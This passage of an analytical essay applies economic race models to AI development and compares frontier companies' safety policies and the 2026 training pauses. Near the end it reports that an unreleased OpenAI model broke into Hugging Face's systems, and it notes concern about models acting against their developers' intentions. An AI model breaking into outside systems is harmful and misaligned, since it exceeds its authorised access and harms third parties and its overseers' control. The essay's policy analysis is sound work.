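Companies would gain from consolidation even if it did nothing for safety. In the Cournot market from the earlier examples, two firms with unit costs of 50 earn about 278 each, or 556 together. If they merged, they would earn 625, and the price would rise from about 67 to 75. A company's claim that a merger would make development safer is therefore weak evidence by itself. The same is true when an existing company makes that claim about safety rules expensive enough to keep new firms out.

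A publicly funded project could offer a safer alternative without giving a private company a monopoly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve welfare, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. The small model gives less reason for optimism. If a public laboratory that puts 10 per cent into speed joins two private firms, the firms raise their shares from 33 to 36 per cent because they have another rival, and the overall risk of disaster falls by only about half a percentage point. If the public laboratory replaces one of the firms instead, the remaining firm cuts its share to 23 per cent.

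Companies could also stay separate and agree on a slower pace, as in Gan's common rule. They would still compete for customers, so the agreement need not raise prices as a merger would. Competition law may still block such an agreement, since it restricts agreements between rivals. Gan suggests treating agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting them from competition law would be harmless.

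## Whether being ahead makes a developer safer

The firms in the small model start level and choose the same speed. If one of them is ahead, each firm's choice depends on how secure the lead is. A leader that expects to stay ahead can spend more on safety without losing its lead, but one that may soon be overtaken can't. A laggard with no hope of winning has little reason to race, while one that could still win by cutting corners on safety may risk it.

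### A head start in the small model

Suppose two firms again race for a prize worth 1, but the leader has a head start that makes its speed count three times as much. The leader puts a share x of its resources into speed and the laggard puts in a share y. As before, each firm's remaining share is the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. The firms can expect

leader: 3x(1 − x) / (3x + y)

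laggard: y(1 − y) / (3x + y).

Their best choices satisfy

leader: 3x² = y(1 − 2x)

laggard: y² = 3x(1 − 2y).

Combining the two gives 9x³ − 2x² − 4x + 1 = 0. The only solution that leaves both shares between 0 and 1 is x = 0.255, which makes y = 0.397. The leader therefore puts about 25 per cent into speed and the laggard about 40 per cent, compared with 33 per cent each when they are level. The leader wins 66 per cent of the time, so the overall risk of disaster is 0.66 × 0.255 + 0.34 × 0.397, or about 30 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when the two are level.

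The improvement is small because the laggard's recklessness offsets much of the leader's caution. The laggard wins only a third of the races but causes 45 per cent of the disasters. Safety improves more when the leader has a bigger head start.

| Leader's speed counts | Leader's share in speed | Laggard's share in speed | Laggard's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 33% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
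| 3 times as much | 25% | 40% | 34% | 30% |
| 10 times as much | 17% | 44% | 21% | 23% |
| 100 times as much | 6% | 48% | 7% | 9% |

The leader can slow down and still win most of the time. A distant laggard has an incentive to speed up, because doubling its speed nearly doubles its small chance of winning.

The laggard never gives up in this table because racing costs it nothing. If taking part cost 0.15, a laggard facing a threefold disadvantage would stay in, because it expects 0.21 from the race. One facing a tenfold disadvantage expects only 0.11, so it would quit. The leader could then put almost everything into safety, which would cut the risk in that race from 23 per cent to almost nothing.

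### When a laggard gambles

A lead does not always reduce the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that compete to be first to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can use the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that goes ahead can choose a powerful version or a weaker one that it understands well enough to use more safely. Each state's knowledge grows partly by luck, so the laggard may catch up.

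The result depends on how hostile the two states are to each other. Suppose the laggard values its own victory at 100 and a disaster at 0. If it rushes the technology, it has an equal chance of winning and of causing a disaster, so rushing is worth 50 to it. If it waits, the leader will win safely. The laggard will therefore wait if it values the leader's victory at 60, but rush if it is more hostile and values that victory at 20.

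If the hostile laggard catches up, it has an even chance of winning safely. Waiting is then worth 60, the average of 100 and 20, so it no longer rushes. In this case the race is safer when the two are level. But a hostile laggard may be so far behind that it would rarely win even by rushing. If rushing led to its own victory 10 per cent of the time, disaster 50 per cent of the time and the leader's victory otherwise, it would be worth only 18, and the laggard would wait.

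Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is most dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard can still win. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, a gap makes the race safer. A dangerous laggard can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may rush to finish before the laggard gambles.

Research that makes the technology safer can raise the risk of disaster by making a laggard more willing to rush, an effect *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls risk compensation. In the example, suppose researchers reduce the rushed version's chance of disaster from 50 to 30 per cent. Rushing is now worth 70, so the less hostile laggard, which would have waited, rushes instead, and the risk rises from zero to 30 per cent. The hostile laggard would have rushed anyway, so in its case the research lowers the risk from 50 to 30 per cent.

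### What rivals know about the gap

A lead can affect a developer's caution only if the developer has some idea that it is ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race is more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model and usually reaches a more favourable conclusion about such openness.

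Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the competitor with the best performance, meaning capability minus safety level, always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead give a competitor whose performance is better by d a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + e^(−md)).

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning if m is 4 and an 88 per cent chance if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when a technology requires searching through many untested ideas, and high when it is a new version of an existing one.

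Suppose both sides know each other's capabilities and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Let s be a competitor's safety level and q its rival's chance of winning. A little more safety raises the value of winning in the proportion 1/s and lowers the chance of winning in the proportion mq. The best safety level is therefore

s = 1 / (mq),

up to the maximum of 1. A leader is more careful because its rival has a smaller chance of winning. Solving for both sides gives these figures.

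| Decisiveness | Gap in capability | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| m = 4 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 46% |
| m = 20 | None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| m = 20 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 76% |

Learning that the gap is wide therefore makes competitors safer overall, while learning that it is narrow leads them to cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than each side knowing only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies to that exception, because in their model the best performer is certain to win.

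A leader can also keep racing against a rival that is far behind because it doesn't know the rival's position. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. They attribute the preference for speed in the project partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They quote Albert Einstein as saying in a 1947 issue of *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

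In their basic model, only the winner uses the technology. When they let the loser's choices affect the danger too, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows. A lead may then offer little protection, because it makes the laggard less careful. Suppose both firms in the small model released their systems, either could cause a disaster, and the firms made the same choices as before. With a threefold head start, the chance of at least one disaster would be 55 per cent, almost the same as the 56 per cent when the firms are level.

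### How far a leader goes before it stops

In all of these models except Stafford and colleagues', each competitor chooses only once, but real developers can watch one another and decide when to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The more advanced technology determines the hazard rate of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Only development is dangerous, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped.

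A firm that continues a little longer raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. If its rival's technology stays where it is, the firm should stop when the hazard rate reaches the growth rate of its profits. The interest rate makes no difference because it affects the possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology makes a firm's market more valuable and also wins it a larger share. For a firm with a lead of d years of development, the growth rate of profit from continuing is

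0.3 + 1 / (e^d + 1).

The second term is the gain in market share, which shrinks as the lead grows because the leader already has most of the market. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The table shows when a leader would stop if its rival had already stopped.

| Rival's position | Profit growth when the leader stops | Years of development | Risk of disaster by then |
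|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.80 a year | 3.5 | 78% |
| One year behind | 0.57 a year | 2.6 | 60% |
| Never started | 0.43 a year | 1.9 | 44% |

A larger lead makes the leader stop earlier. Fudenberg and Koh call the last row the monopolist's stopping point and prove that at least one firm always goes that far. The first row is an upper limit if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If one firm stops at 3.5 years, the other will stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

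Firms that start level may not benefit from the leader's caution. One of them has to stop first and accept a smaller market share, and with these figures Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which neither stops before the limit. If the firms' market shares were fixed, both would stop after one year, with a 22 per cent risk of disaster.

### Slow news and doubts about the rival

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then loses ground while the danger continues. If the news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, although both would be better off if they stopped together.

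However, the delay may have to be very long. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing brings a disaster after one year on average. Development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average, so slow news alone is a weak explanation for endless racing in this example. If news comes sooner, a firm has more to gain by stopping and hoping that its rival will follow. When news is fast enough to prevent endless racing, firms may still go past the upper limit, by an amount that shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

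Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and will never stop. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, both firms race forever in every equilibrium if each thinks there is less than a 9 per cent chance that the other is rational. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 per cent, a firm can be better off stopping first. If each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 per cent. These thresholds are low because a disaster is so likely that firms lose little by trying to stop.

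Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help firms that distrust each other. If each sees only an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational, they can still stop together when the news takes three years on average. When it takes one year, they race forever in every equilibrium, because each loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops first. When it takes six months, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

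All these results assume that the danger ends when development does. If existing systems remain dangerous, a firm that stops still faces the current hazard rate, so its decision depends on how much further development would add. Fudenberg and Koh show that it should then stop when its profit growth falls to

increase in the hazard rate / (interest rate + hazard rate).

Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and another year of development would add 0.1 to the hazard rate. A firm whose hazard rate is already 0.1 stops once its profit growth falls below 50 per cent a year, while one whose hazard rate is already 0.9 stops only when growth falls below 10 per cent. A firm that already faces severe danger has little future profit to protect, so it takes further risks more readily.

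### Pausing until safety catches up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, assumes that existing systems remain dangerous and lets firms pause and resume. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, the hazard rate depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

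The paper compares constant racing with pacing, which means developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under pacing, the follower races until it draws level. The leader races to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at speed g. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

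A leader that slows down gives up its lead. This makes sense only if the danger is high enough or its rival will also slow down after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had kept racing.

Whether firms race or pace depends on the hazard rate. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate α of 40 per cent and lowers its rival's at a rate β of 30 per cent. Safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, so g = 0.5, and the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. The two cut-off points are

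lower: (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.05 a year

upper: (1 − g)α = 0.20 a year.

Each firm's profit grows by 10 per cent a year when both firms race and by 5 per cent when both pace. If the hazard rate is below 5 per cent, joint pacing is therefore not worthwhile, and racing is the only equilibrium.

A firm that slows down alone gives up 20 percentage points of growth a year, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard rate is between 5 and 20 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither wants to slow down if the other will always race. Above 20 per cent, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

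Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm that keeps to the safety threshold gives up less growth. The cut-off points would fall to 2 and 8 per cent if safety advanced at 80 per cent of racing speed. If the hazard rate rises the further a firm goes above the safety threshold, firms that care more about distant profits also have more reason to pace.

The model takes the speed of safety research as given, so it can show whether a leader will wait for safety work to catch up, but not whether it will use its lead to do more of that work. In Gan's model, companies fund safety research themselves, but none of them starts ahead.

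### Capabilities that rivals can't see

Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can build a lead in secret. The paper considers a fixed delay between developing a system and releasing it. The system earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only on release. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. If safety advances at half speed, a two-year delay allows a secret lead worth a year of full-speed work.

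At an interest rate of 15 per cent, the earlier example gives these limits on how long capabilities can stay hidden.

| Hazard rate above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which firms can still pace |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing is impossible |
| 6% a year | 8 months |
| 10% a year | 3.3 years |
| 15% a year | 8.1 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. The paper suggests that outside evaluators who track a company's internal work could shorten the delay before its rivals learn of its progress. Firms might still race, because racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model however short the delay is.

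### People in a safe-or-unsafe race

There is little direct evidence on how people trade safety for speed. To test this, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a game derived from the model in *To regulate or not*. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

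A safe player earned 1 in a round if the other player was also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe player earned 2.4 and 2.0 in the same two cases. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player in front won a prize of 100, or the players split it if they were level.

A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum. The table gives the expected earnings from three simple plans in a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe.

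| Plan | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe round is enough to beat such a rival and adds little risk, so even the 90 per cent group had a strong reason to be unsafe occasionally.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. But they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict who would act unsafely.

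The model in *To regulate or not* suggests that the two groups in the experiment should differ. In that model, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, and the prize matters much more than the earnings from each round. Safe development is better for the population as a whole if the risk is above 33 per cent, but it spreads only if the risk is above 78 per cent. One group in the experiment faced a risk below 78 per cent and the other a risk above it. But the games differ in their details, and the model describes a population that gradually copies successful strategies, while the experiment had each pair play a short race.

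Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings need confirmation from new data. They used logistic regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice, with a positive coefficient meaning higher odds.

| Factor | Without the player's first choice | With the player's first choice |
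|---|---|---|
| Rival was unsafe in the last round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Each step ahead, additional effect if the player was unsafe in the last round | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) |

The clearest pattern is that players are more likely to make an unsafe choice after a rival makes one. The odds rise by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9, at least for a player who is level with the rival and whose own last move was safe.

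The evidence about position is weaker. In the second version, when both players have just been safe, being a step ahead lowers the odds by about a quarter, and being a step behind raises them by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it isn't significant in the first version. A step is also a large gap, because a player gains only half a step from one unsafe round against a safe rival.

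In the second version, the last row of the table reverses the pattern for players who have just been unsafe while their rival was safe. For them, the two position effects add up to 0.170, so being further ahead goes with a slightly higher chance of another unsafe choice. Winners were also unsafe more often than losers on average, as expected when unsafe development is faster. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore stronger than these results justify.

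The rules of the game may explain part of the effect. Only a winner or a tied winner could suffer the setback, so a player who was sure to lose could earn 1.4 more per round by being unsafe, at no risk. A trailing player who was unsafe might have been trying to catch up, or might have given up and taken the extra money. In a real race, a laggard that caused a disaster would probably suffer from it too.

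This also helps explain why followers slowed down in Kassab and Xie's patent race but tended to be less safe in this race. Going faster cost money in the patent race, but here it paid more in every round.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so the study extends their work and is not an independent check on it.

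The models followed different strategies. Some were unsafe about equally often overall but responded differently to the level of risk, to a rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. The human finding about falling behind therefore may not hold for AI systems in general. The models also tended towards more extreme strategies than people did.

Before interpreting the models' choices, Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game, mainly with 41 questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of the race. A model could recall the rules well and still get the state of the race wrong or miscalculate its expected earnings. Supplying the correct arithmetic could change a model's later choices, and so could relabeling the two actions, even though the game stayed the same. An unsafe choice may therefore reflect a mistake or the wording of the instructions more than a willingness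 to take risks.

They also ran races with three to five models and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. Those races also changed the rewards, so even a consistent effect would have been hard to attribute to the number of rivals alone. Two safe companies earn 1 each per round, but five safe companies lose 0.2 each, because they share the same income while each still pays for safety.

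## How frontier AI companies compare with the models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are incumbents that already earn money from AI systems, and they are also racing one another to build better ones. Nobody knows how large the prize is or where the race ends, so no single model describes them. But outsiders can check some of the conditions that the models' predictions depend on, including how long leads last, how laggards close the gap and how much companies know about one another.

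### Who leads, and for how long

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and Epoch's count in 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay at the top, at just over three months.

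The count treats each model separately, so a model can lose the lead to the same company's next model. A company that released three leading models in a row, each of which led for seven weeks, would stay in the lead for 21 weeks. So companies may keep the lead for longer than the median for a single model.

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. It also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

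The lag depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for two specific skills. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

| Models that trail | Measure | Lag behind the best closed or US models |
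|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Epoch's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight | Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Chinese | Epoch's general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

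The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private testers may run open models on outside hosts whose versions perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap in private tests. But the post reports essentially the same trend in both kinds of test.

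A few American companies overtake one another every few months, while companies outside that group keep competing even though their models stay several months behind. In Piazza and Zheng's model, a laggard quits once it is two steps behind, so either the trailing companies are closer than that or catching up costs them less than it does in the model.

### Why changes in rank don't reveal spending

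Frequent overtaking is consistent with action-reaction, in which the laggard invests more than the leader, but it can also happen when no company changes its spending.

Suppose two companies each release a new model every 14 weeks, with their release dates seven weeks apart, and each model scores 4 points more than the same company's last one. If the first company's models score 150, 154 and 158 and the second company's score 152, 156 and 160, the lead changes with every release. The companies could be spending the same amount, or one could be spending twice as much as the other for the same gains, so the changes in the lead don't show which company spends more. The same objection applies to Lerner's evidence on disk drives.

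In Doraszelski's race, the laggard can outspend the leader throughout and still usually lose. So a company that never reaches the top of an index may be spending more than any company above it.

### Who spends

No frontier company regularly publishes what it spends on computing power for research, so most comparisons use capital spending, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. For 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $91 billion, and Meta reported about $72 billion. Meta spent more relative to its revenue, at about 36 per cent compared with about 23 per cent for Alphabet.

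Meta is the clearest candidate for a laggard that tries harder, since it has spent on this scale while other companies' models usually ranked higher. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is another candidate because it built one of the world's largest AI data centres before it had much revenue.

These capital spending figures are a poor measure of research spending. Google also uses its data centres for its search engine and cloud customers, and Meta uses its own to select the posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so part of what they use is counted in the capital spending of cloud companies, including Google.

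Total spending can be a misleading guide to how much research a company does. If a leader spends $40 billion on data centres and uses a quarter of the capacity for research, its research share is worth $10 billion. A laggard with few customers might spend only $25 billion but use three quarters of the capacity for research, a share worth almost $19 billion, or nearly twice the leader's.

A data centre can also switch from serving customers to training models, so its owner can use it for a burst of research later. Because rivals can see it being built, it is the kind of commitment that might deter a challenger, although Meta and xAI have built theirs while behind in the race.

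Advertising profits give Google and Meta the kind of advantage that Schumpeter saw in large firms, but younger companies have raised similar sums from investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is more than Meta's capital spending in 2025.

### Does Google have too much to lose?

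Of the frontier AI companies, Google most resembles Arrow's monopolist. It earns much of its income from search ads, and people who ask an AI assistant their questions may search less. The replacement effect would therefore give Google a reason to invest less in AI.

The strength of that reason depends on what rivals would do. Suppose search earns a company 100 a year, and an AI assistant would earn 120 but would make search worthless. If nobody else could build an assistant, having one would add only 20 to the company's income. If a rival is certain to launch one, the company loses its search income either way, and having the winning assistant is worth up to 120.

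Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google was closer to the first situation. It had built conversational models but had not put them on general release. The replacement effect could explain this, but so could a large company's worry about embarrassing mistakes. Since then, several rivals have been selling assistants, so Google can do little to postpone the loss of search income by slowing its own research. Free entry removes the replacement effect in Etro's model for the same reason. Google's heavy capital spending is consistent with the removal of that effect, but also with the efficiency effect.

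OpenAI and Anthropic now have existing sales, and a new model from Anthropic partly replaces the sales of its last one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, a newsletter for the computing industry, that Anthropic's revenue is running at more than $65 billion a year. But they also judge that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks behind that revenue. An old model's sales would therefore shrink even if Anthropic released nothing new, and an incumbent in that position has little reason to delay its next model.

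### How laggards catch up

Open-weight releases are a large spillover. A company that is behind can start from a rival's published model instead of training its own, and the papers released with these models often explain how the developers made them.

A laggard can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, describes distillation as a concern for more capable models. The policy's history records that in 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation. Distillation resembles the free imitation in Aghion and colleagues' model, because the laggard can close the gap without matching the leader's research. But it can only bring the laggard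 close to the model it copies, so it explains a short lag better than it explains overtaking.

Knowledge also moves between companies when researchers change jobs. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new laboratory. Such hiring is one way for a well-funded company that has had less recent success to buy experience.

A follower also saves money by waiting, because chips and training methods improve. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, a company seven months behind would pay about two thirds of what the leader had paid to get there. But it would only have matched the model the leader had seven months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues make a similar distinction about DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025. They say that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do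 such work.

### What keeps leaders ahead

A company that already sells a good model has an advantage, because its revenue pays for more computing power. AI that speeds up AI research might give it a bigger advantage.

Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, so it can't show whether leaders gain more from this help than laggards do.

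If a company's AI models speed up its research, past work makes current work more productive, and Doraszelski's prediction that the laggard will spend more may not hold. The leader's advantage is smaller if rivals can buy access to the same model, and larger if the leader uses its best model internally for months before selling it.

A steady lag in months could hide this effect. Suppose two companies are four months apart, and each doubles its speed when its models reach a certain level. In the four months before the laggard reaches that level, the leader does as much work as it used to do in eight. The laggard then doubles its speed too and needs four months to cover the same ground. The lag is still four months, but the difference in ability is twice as large as before. Epoch's two estimates for open-weight models show little sign of this yet, since the average gap was about 7 points in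 the earlier one and 8 in the later one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to slow this kind of feedback. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. The median model stays on top of Epoch's index for only seven weeks, so a company that adopted the longer wait alone might lose its lead before it could use its own model in research. This helps explain why Anthropic chose a much shorter wait.

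### Anthropic's condition about a lead

Some companies' safety policies take their position in the race into account. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that commitment with several that depend on competitors.

The condition about a lead applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model, roughly, as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

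This is close to the best policy in the models where a leader has room to be cautious. It also shares their weakness, because the obligation disappears when the race is close. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the obligation may seldom apply. Even a lead of a few months adds little safety in the example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. The risk of disaster by the time the leader stops is 78 per cent when the firms are level, 76 per cent with a seven-week lead and 73 per cent with a four-month lead.

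Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very costly precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

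Theory only partly supports the argument about weaker rivals. In the small model from earlier, the overall risk rises only slightly when a cautious developer leaves a race against two less careful firms, and in Gan's model, a company that slows down alone reduces the risk. Anthropic's case therefore depends on how much everyone else benefits from safety research that only a frontier company can do, which both models leave out. That benefit may be large, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has an incentive to overestimate it.

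In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who pushed for the change accepts that many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The company had always kept the right to revise the policy. The July 2026 version keeps the condition about a lead and adds that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

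### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the opposite case, in which a rival is less careful. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

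| Situation | Whose policy | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clearly no rival will have one soon | Anthropic | Delay until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every rival with such a model can show strong safety measures | Anthropic | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Anthropic | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
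| A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Possibly weaken its own safeguards, but not to the rival's level |

The last condition limits how far such a clause can lower standards. If two companies both followed that condition, neither could use the clause to undercut the other, because each would have to stay the more protective of the two. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower their standards towards its own. The outcome then depends on the least careful company that can build a dangerous system. That company may not be one of the leaders, since open-weight models are a few months behind.

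The clause still appears to be in force, but its future is uncertain. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level of danger, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and its link to the framework still led to the 2025 update. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since.

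People can also disagree about when a written rule applies. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached the "High" level for cybersecurity in February 2026. Outside experts said the framework required extra protection in case the model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that this applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The requirement is in a row headed "Long-range Autonomy", but the text of that row mentions only High or Critical capability, so each side had some support in the framework.

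### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed down in the second half of 2026 without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI acted after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it found that Astra might be unusually dangerous in cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further pauses in internal training and the decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

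Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision.

A six-week delay is almost as long as the median model's stay at the top of Epoch's index. If Anthropic really is progressing twice as fast as a year ago, it also loses as much progress in those six weeks as it would have lost in 12 weeks then. The final loss could be smaller, since the company may be able to shorten later stages of the work.

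The pauses don't prove that being ahead lets a company be more careful. OpenAI's came after it learned that its systems were more dangerous than it had thought, and in the pacing models a firm that faces a high enough hazard rate slows down even if its rival won't. Anthropic's delay fits the idea of a cautious leader better, though its lead, if it had one, was short. A fair comparison would also require data on how often companies further behind postpone releases for safety reasons, but a company whose model is simply late has good reason to attribute the delay to caution.

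According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Investors did not penalise Anthropic, whose shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of its announcement. However, a share price can move for many reasons in one day, and Amodei's essay that day also called for regulation that might favour established companies.

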